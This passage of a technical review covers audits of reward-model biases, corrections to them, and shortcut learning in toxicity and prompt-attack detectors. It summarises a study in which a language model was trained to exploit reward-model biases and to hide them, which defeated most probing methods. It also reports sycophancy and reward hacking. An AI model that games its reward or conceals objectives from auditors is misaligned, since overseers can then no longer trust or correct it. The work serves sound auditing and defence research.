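Other features are less clear-cut. In two of the three printed examples for suggesting a mental health professional, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." The same is true of all three examples for the feature about mistakes that get people caught. Adding almost any polite sentence to a one-line refusal might raise its score, so these features need a placebo edit, such as adding a neutral sentence of the same length.

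### What the search could have missed

Wang and colleagues tested whether the proposal step overlooks biases by planting biases toward three features that a simple program can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. For answers with the feature, they added a bonus to the reward and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores.

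The proposer often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that it names whatever stands out in the answers, whether or not it correlates with a high score. The feature's frequency mattered more. The proposer did best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it.

Each condition had only ten trials, so five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. All three features are well known, and a language model could easily think of them unprompted. The researchers conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, which seems fair, but the test provides little evidence about whether the search would find biases as odd as triple spaces.

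They also compared three searches of different depths, each with 320 candidates per topic. One used five rounds with four variations per survivor, another used three rounds with eight, and the third tested all its candidates in a single round. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, and the single-round search found the fewest. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced findings, so the ranking could be due to chance. Some of the five-round search's advantage may also come from retesting, because a candidate that survives several rounds has passed several batches of prompts.

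Fein and colleagues independently audited the same reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, for biases they already suspected, including sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise answered correctly, the model favored the wrong answer 30.8% of the time. One of the 20 topics Wang and colleagues searched was users who firmly believe a misconception. Sycophancy ought to show up there, but they reported no findings from that topic.

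There are at least two possible reasons. The search avoids features that require major changes to an answer, and switching from disagreement to agreement is a major change. It also discards any feature the judge prefers, so it can't find a bias that the judge shares. Wang and colleagues used only one judge, though they expect any capable judge to give similar results. A developer would benefit from running standard tests for known biases alongside an open search.

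The results also come from one family of reward models and from prompts that language models wrote for 20 hand-picked topics. Wang and colleagues tried to build the topics from real conversations but had trouble getting coherent, non-toxic groups of prompts. It is therefore unknown how often real users would encounter these biases.

### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues' search starts again for every topic. *RewardExplainer* instead trains a language model that can explain the reward model's preference between any two answers in one pass:

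1. GPT-4o suggests explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and a smaller model learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Each explanation faces the two editing tests described earlier, one that adds the behaviour and one that removes it.
4. The smaller model trains on explanations that passed and ones that failed, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred outputs more probable and the rejected ones less so.

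Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If the edits moved scores at random, half would pass each test and a quarter would pass both, so the 38% to 48% pass rate reported earlier probably overstates the true success rate.

To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what was left into six mechanisms:

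- padding that adds words but little content
- polished, formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details or feelings back to them
- covering related uses that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

Using human choices to identify defects avoids relying on a model judge, but a human choice reflects the whole answer. A person may have rejected an answer for a factual error unrelated to its polished wording. The disagreements among 50 pairs are also limited evidence for six mechanisms. Two of them, assertive wording and stated uncertainty, conflict with each other. Both could be real if the reward model rewards them in different contexts, but the descriptions don't specify the contexts.

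The researchers then tried to train the biases away. For each mechanism, GPT-4o added the behaviour to the rejected answers in existing preference pairs, and a separate check confirmed that the preferred answer was still better. They retrained three reward models on an equal mix of these edited pairs and ordinary ones, and trained control models on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that test for shortcuts and on JudgeBench, which tests general ability. Each cell lists the original model, the control and the model trained on the mix, in that order.

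| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The edited pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where they account for most of the gain in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. But the control doesn't show that the discovery step was necessary. Testing that would require a comparison with pairs edited to contain well-known biases, such as length and overconfidence, which might have worked just as well.

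### Correction as a test of discovery

If a reward model uses a shortcut, removing the shortcut should raise accuracy where it favours the wrong answer, lower accuracy where it favours the right one, and leave accuracy about the same where both answers have the feature equally. RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, has a split for each case. The wrong answer has the more attractive style in the Hard split, the right answer has it in the Easy split, and the styles match in the Normal split.

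Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *SteerRM* to test a correction for Markdown formatting. They wrote 500 answers in two versions, with and without Markdown, and ran both through reward models with sparse autoencoders. They picked the ten features whose activity differed most strongly and consistently between the versions, then set those features to zero whenever the model scored an answer.

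In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, or word overlap with the prompt. They then fixed each of those neurons at its median value, which altered less than 2% of the network. For comparison, they tested an existing correction that estimates how the reward depends on length and subtracts that part.

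| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing ten autoencoder features | Average of six | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |
| The same, with features chosen on a different model | Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 |
| Subtracting the average Markdown difference, without an autoencoder | Skywork | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 |
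| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
| Fixing neurons at their medians | GRM (2B) | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| Fixing neurons at their medians | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |

Zeroing the ten features produces the expected pattern, which is good evidence that the reward models use them. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks only from about 42 to 30 points, so most of the reliance on style remains. Accuracy averaged over the three splits barely changes.

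In the next three rows, Hard accuracy ends up above Easy accuracy, so the model now does better when the wrong answer has the attractive style. The correction has reversed the style bias, even though these rows look like the best corrections in the Hard column alone. In Tulu 3, it also removed something useful, since Normal accuracy fell by ten points. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3 uses the same features to judge how clear or well structured an answer is.

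Fixing neurons avoids this damage but changes little. Shinoda and colleagues chose neurons that correlate with length or formatting, but such neurons don't necessarily affect the reward. The share of neurons altered was also about 20 times as large in GRM as in FsfairX, which may explain why only GRM improved on the Hard split.

*BiasReducer* edits only the reward model's final layer, which turns activations into a score. It learns a direction for each of seven preset attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It reduces the weight the final layer gives to each direction as far as it can without losing too much accuracy on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the edits for the top few attributes. This step doesn't require knowing which answers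 are right.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard split of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a benchmark where people's choices conflict with style. Choosing the edits separately for each dataset mattered, because the single edit that had worked best on the original data raised accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by only 1.0 point, compared with 6.9 points for the full method.

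These benchmarks concentrate on cases where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer, so a model that had merely reversed its preference for the shortcut would also score well. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against this, but results on the Easy split would be more convincing. The 50.8% figure is no better than guessing. On those pairs, the edited models have stopped following style but haven't learned to recognise what people preferred.

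The same correction can help one reward model and harm another. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Qwen-based Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B, where removing the directions at half strength left it unchanged. The preference for confident wording was apparently a shortcut in the Qwen-based model but carried some useful information in Skywork-V2-8B.

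A real shortcut may also have little effect on accuracy. When Fein and colleagues used five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to maths questions, removing the length direction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

The growth in answer length during RLHF and the spread of "goblin" in ChatGPT, both described earlier, show that a language model can learn a reward model's biases. A more controlled test is to train two copies of the same language model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and compare them.

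*BiasReducer* includes such an experiment with RM-Mistral-7B. The researchers trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers for quality, verbosity and sycophancy.

| Language model | Reward model used | Words | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
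| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The original reward model made both language models wordier and more sycophantic, and the edited one largely prevented this without lowering quality. The two reward models differed only in their final layer, so the edit probably caused the improvement. The changes in sycophancy are small, though, and a single AI judge measured them.

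Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained language models on these pairs with DPO. With GRM, the average length of Gemma-2-9B's answers rose from 1,323 to 1,538, bold markers per answer rose from 14.8 to 21.2, and exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.42 to 0.50. With FsfairX, length also increased, but exclamation marks fell to 0.24. This fits the training pairs, in which GRM had favoured the answer with more exclamation marks 68% of the time and FsfairX only 52%.

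With GRM, a simple length penalty cut the average length to 1,194 but raised exclamation marks to 0.66, and the more careful length correction raised them to 0.62. This looks like the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about, in which suppressing one bias strengthens another. But with the length penalty, the chosen answer was the one with more exclamation marks 59% of the time, down from 68%, so it is unclear why the trained model used more of them. Neither correction raised exclamation marks with FsfairX, and the increase with GRM may be noise.

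All these experiments concern biases that researchers already knew about. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model, so nobody knows whether such a model would produce triple spaces or invented quotations. The quotations are the greater concern, because language models already invent details.

Anthropic's hidden-objective study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), began with the trained model. The researchers deliberately taught a language model to exploit reward-model biases and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B:

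1. The model trained on synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. It then trained with DPO on pairs of its own answers. A classifier scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
3. A final round of DPO taught it not to admit what it was doing.

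After step 2, the model exploited the biases more often, including the five that step 2 had never rewarded. Supervised training on high-scoring answers alone carried over to those five less well. The experiment shows that a language model can pick up a habit it was never rewarded for if it was trained on documents that describe reward models as favouring that habit. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF transmits a reward model's biases, because the classifier's count replaced a real reward model and the documents had described all 52 biases.

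The last step is also a reason to audit the reward model directly. Before that step, an automated questioner could get the language model to describe the biases, but afterwards the model almost never did, even when the questioner already knew what they were. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the replication.

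Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the model's internal features. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model recommended films, urged people to vote or quoted a country's population, and when it read the documents about the biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms. The researchers are unsure whether finding this feature would have led an audit team to the hidden objective.

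## Auditing toxicity classifiers and prompt-attack detectors

A safety classifier's labels can be checked, so an auditor can look for groups of texts it mislabels as well as features that change its score. Ravuru and Srivastava's audit covers every step from proposing features to correcting the classifier, on sentiment, toxicity and inference tasks. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

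### How 625 proposals became ten features

The pipeline starts with 5,000 training examples, with equal numbers for each label.

1. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Qwen3-32B checks the code against its results on the same batch, GPT-4o repairs faulty code, and the program merges duplicates. This left 172 of 625 proposals on the inference task and 223 of 1,695 on toxicity.
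3. The program tests each rule against each label on 70% of the examples, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05. The odds ratio must also be at least 1.5.
4. Rules that pass must do so again on the other 30%.
5. The program drops rules that match more than 90% of the texts with a label, since they may simply define it. It also drops rules if fewer than 35% of the matching texts have the label. It then ranks the rest and keeps ten.
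6. A screen checks whether the classifier overpredicts the associated label when the feature is present.
7. GPT-4o edits the feature out of real examples, and the program measures how the classifier's output changes.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that shuffling the labels at random would produce an association at least as strong as the one in the data. One of the ten inference rules checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "don't". The published rates imply that about 158 of the 500 contradictions used in step 4 contained one, compared with about 140 of the 1,000 other pairs. The odds ratio is (158/342) / (140/860), or about 2.8.

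A large odds ratio can rest on very few texts. The largest of the ten, 10.01, is for "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no". The published rates imply that only about six pairs in step 4 matched this rule, five of them contradictions.

All ten inference rules passed the screen in step 6 for both BERT and RoBERTa, although four of them later failed the editing test for RoBERTa. The screen uses only examples whose true label differs from the one associated with the rule, and selecting by label can bias the comparison, as selecting chosen responses did in the earlier example. Non-contradictory pairs that contain "never" may also resemble contradictions in other ways.

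### Which features the edits confirmed

In step 7, code checks that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A confirmed feature must meet the 3-point threshold described earlier, with a p-value below 0.01. One full run on the inference task cost less than $10.

The table shows five of the ten inference rules. The changes in probability are for BERT.

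| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
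| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last rule failed on both models, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it. The test had only 27 distinct pairs, and BERT's probability fell more than it did for two of the rules that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of the size they measured about two-thirds of the time. The three rules confirmed only for BERT are better evidence that a model does not always use a strong association. These rules had odds ratios from 3.35 to 8.05, but removing them changed RoBERTa's output by less than 3 points.

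Edits that remove several features at once give only an upper bound on each feature's effect. In a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal, for example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown" in one sentence and removed "all" from the other. This edit removed four of the ten features, so the whole change in probability counts towards each of the four.

For sentiment, the pipeline selected ten features in each of two film-review datasets. Only five in one dataset and eight in the other occurred in enough texts to test, and removing them changed BERT's output by an average of 0.26 and 0.67 points, respectively. Editing evidently doesn't confirm every selected feature. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, a weakness discussed earlier, and the test involved only one model and one training run.

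BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and have only about 100 million parameters each. The researchers chose them because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses, and the pipeline rediscovered the two best known, word overlap and negation. Larger models may rely on other features. This is less of a concern for prompt-attack detectors, since some are just as small, such as the 86-million-parameter version of Meta's PromptGuard 2.

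### Identity terms and toxicity

CivilComments has annotations for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't give these annotations to the pipeline, but six of its ten rules contained identity words, and those six together covered every group except male and female. Of the other four rules, one was based on terms such as "racism" and "sexism", and the rest on insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

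Joint edits that removed these features lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points. The ten rules overlap, since four of them include the words "black" and "white". Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, but a toxicity classifier arguably should react to insults. An edit can also make a comment much milder but still toxic, in which case a lower probability would be correct. The human check of 50 toxicity edits would not catch this, because it measured only whether the feature was gone and whether the label still applied.

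To correct the classifiers, the researchers used *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only the final layer:

1. For each confirmed feature, divide the training comments into four groups: toxic with the feature, toxic without it, non-toxic with it and non-toxic without it.
2. Sample the same number of comments from each group, so that the feature no longer predicts the label.
3. Combine the samples for all the features and retrain the final layer on them.

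They measured the result by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one identity. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups based on human annotations.

The table compares ways of finding the features, with the same correction applied to BERT each time. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

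| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Single words ranked by pointwise mutual information | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| Language-model proposals with no statistical tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| Single words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| Full pipeline | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

The top ten single words were all insults, so the word-based correction had no identity groups to balance. It still achieved nearly half of the full pipeline's improvement. A likely reason is that the method balances the labels as well as the features. Most comments in the dataset are non-toxic, and the uncorrected BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing many of them. Retraining on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments would make it flag more comments of every kind. A control with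 balanced labels and randomly chosen groups would show how much of the gain came from balancing the labels.

The benefit of the features also depended on the correction method. Another method, *product of experts*, trains the classifier alongside a simple model given only the suspected features, so that the classifier learns to rely on them less. With this method, the pipeline's features gave lower worst-group accuracy than the single words (66.0% versus 69.3%). Training with them weakened the link between identity and toxicity, so BERT wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities but missed more toxic ones.

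These results also provide little evidence that the editing test improves the correction. BERT scored 71.8% with the nine features that passed the stricter single-feature test and 70.7% with all ten, but results varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs. RoBERTa did slightly better with all ten. The editing test is still needed to establish which features a classifier uses, but a developer who only wants balanced training groups may be able to skip it.

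### The same search on preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first five steps on RewardBench 2, leaving out the screening and editing steps, which need a reward model to test. The odds ratio was 161 for refusal phrases in answers to requests involving personal information, as described earlier, and 25.5 for apologetic words in general. Refusing is often the right answer in a safety benchmark, so both figures may mostly reflect what the benchmark is meant to reward.

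Other associations are harder to justify. In the maths portion, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being preferred. In the portion on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for being rejected.

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for evaluating reward models, not a standard training set, so the associations are most useful as a warning about its scores. A reward model that simply gave long answers lower scores would gain points in the portion on focus.

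### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers of prompt-attack detectors usually combine many public datasets, train on some of the prompts and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined how well detectors work on prompts from datasets they were not trained on. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs.

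The main detector is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin evaluated it in two ways:

- *Cross-validation* divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.
- *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

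The detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. For detectors built on three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

Official test splits predicted performance on new datasets no better than cross-validation did. On Mosscap, a password-extraction dataset, accuracy was 99.5% on the official test prompts but 79.4% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. On jayavibhav, a mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Accuracy on SafeGuard, another mixed collection, barely changed. Performance on a new dataset also depended on the underlying language model. The detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

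The pooled AUC may overstate the problem somewhat, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained detectors (Fomin merged two of the datasets for this test), which may not share a common scale. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But the AUC within single mixed datasets also varied widely, from 0.655 to 0.994, so differences in scale can't fully explain the problem.

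### Dataset identity as a confounder

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these, the choice of dataset determines the label, and it also affects the style of the text:

style ← dataset → label

The Enron dataset, for example, consists of harmless business emails. When Fomin left it out of the training data, most of the remaining emails came from datasets of attacks hidden in emails, and the detector flagged 17% of the Enron emails as malicious. It flagged less than 1% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly, another harmless dataset. The detector had probably learned to treat email formatting as a sign of an attack.

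Every prompt in the Mosscap benchmark begins with the same system message, which gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal it. A detector could easily learn to recognise this message and label the whole dataset correctly without using the user's text.

The usual remedy for a confounder is to compare malicious and harmless prompts within the same dataset, which is impossible for the 11 datasets with only one label. Even a perfect adjustment would only correct the estimated link between style and label. If a detector has already learned to use email formatting, changing the formatting would still change its score.

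Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. Information about the dataset is therefore available to an attack detector, but this result doesn't show that the detector uses it.

Fomin then tested more directly whether the detector uses the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the squared length of the detector's weights, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing them lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The detector therefore uses these directions, and some of the information in them helps it recognise attacks in new datasets.

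Even a detector that has learned no shortcuts can lose accuracy on a new dataset. For example, leaving out Mosscap removes nearly all the examples of password extraction from training, so such a detector might do worse on them. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which could be due to missing content or missing style. Missing content is unlikely to explain why accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also left out the other datasets of hidden instructions.

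### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a logistic regression on sparse-autoencoder features and then retrained it once without each dataset. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j with all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient without dataset i, the feature's *retention* is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without Mosscap and 0.3 without jayavibhav. The ratios to the full-data coefficient are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. Retention is the smallest ratio, 0.15, so most of the feature's weight depends on jayavibhav.

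Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) qualified for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. Llama's share would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7. It also rises with the number of features counted, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. Because retention varies continuously, these percentages are more useful for comparing detectors measured the same way than for counting real shortcuts.

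The measure catches some features that a simpler check would miss. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they looked like useful signs of an attack. For one of the six, the coefficient fell to 3% of its original value when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

Low retention can also result from correlated features. Suppose two features both respond to requests to ignore safety rules and are always equally active. The regression gives them coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 with all the data, and 0.6 and 1.4 without one dataset. The first feature's retention is at most 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, so it counts as a shortcut. But the coefficients add up to 2.0 in both cases, so together the two features contribute the same amount to the score. This is a realistic problem because sparse autoencoders often produce near-duplicate features.

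A legitimate feature can also have low retention if only one dataset contains the relevant attack. Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 shortcuts in Llama. A feature that responds to requests for a password would lose much of its coefficient without Mosscap, even though a detector should use it. An auditor could distinguish this feature from one that recognises Mosscap's system message by putting other password requests under a different system message and checking whether the feature still responds.

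Removing all 14 identified shortcuts lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. The result could also mean that some of the 14 were never shortcuts.

### Corrections that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard corrections. All used detectors built on Llama except the last, which used Gemma.

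| Correction | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
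| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The average changes were small, but accuracy on some datasets changed a lot. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on the attacks hidden in tool outputs. Reweighting can't add malicious prompts to a dataset that contains only harmless ones, so the dataset still determines the label. Fomin did only limited tuning, so better settings may exist, especially for the first method, whose results varied between runs.

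Developers could address the cause more directly by adding malicious prompts in the style of each harmless dataset and harmless prompts in the style of each malicious one, so that style would no longer predict the label. Fomin did not test this.

### Harmless prompts with trigger words

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows that a detector has a problem without identifying the words or formats involved. A more targeted test uses harmless prompts that contain a suspected shortcut. NotInject, a set of 339 such prompts, comes from Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*. They built it as follows:

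1. Rank words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and look for words that rank much higher among the attacks.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise remove words that are not typical of attacks.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, with 113 sentences for each number.
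4. Check the sentences with GPT-4o-mini and by hand.

In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open-source detectors on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts, and each classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly. ProtectAI's detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu compare the scores with 50% for random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. NotInject scores are therefore informative only alongside a test of how many attacks the detector catches.

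*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models that screen for harmful content in general on NotInject. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each of five models flagged.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| WildGuard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
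| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 113 prompts per column, 3.5% is four prompts. Granite Guardian's increase from two false alarms to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but the other increases could be. The columns also contain different sentences, rather than the same sentences with and without the trigger words, so something other than those words could explain an increase. Removing the trigger words from the flagged sentences would show whether they caused the false alarms.

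A model that rarely flags NotInject prompts may still have trigger words. NotInject's words come from prompt attacks, and models trained to detect violence or illegal activity may have different triggers. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of these, and the largest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 20%. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2%, but it also did poorly at recognising harmful text.

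Some triggers work only in combination. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist injected instructions without a separate detector. Models trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", whatever the subject. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of such texts on general subjects but 45% to 65% of those about security. Testing the word "ignore" only in everyday sentences would have missed most of SecAlign's false refusals.

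### Harmless prompts about security

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-attack detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They selected 872 from public collections by topic and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. The best detector they trained themselves, based on DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct). This detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the harmless prompts about security from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones.

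Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector assigned high probabilities to its wrong predictions. In one training run, it gave 32% of the 1,472 prompts a probability of at least 0.9 of being an attack. Even at the most favourable threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, it flagged an average of 23% of the prompts from public collections.

Existing detectors at their default settings also had high error rates:

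| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42% | 18% |

These rates apply to prompts chosen to be difficult, so a general chatbot would see far fewer false alarms. A service for programmers or security staff might have rates closer to these.

The obvious correction is to add harmless prompts containing trigger words to the training data. To find these words, Li and Liu gave a detector each token in its vocabulary on its own, much as researchers have done with reward models, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens for further training. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written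 NotInject, using the same instructions, so the detector may have improved partly by learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style.

When Shire and Kim added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data, false alarms on their specially written prompts almost disappeared, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Adding more prompts of the same kind did not help. They did not test whether training on harmless prompts from public collections would work better.
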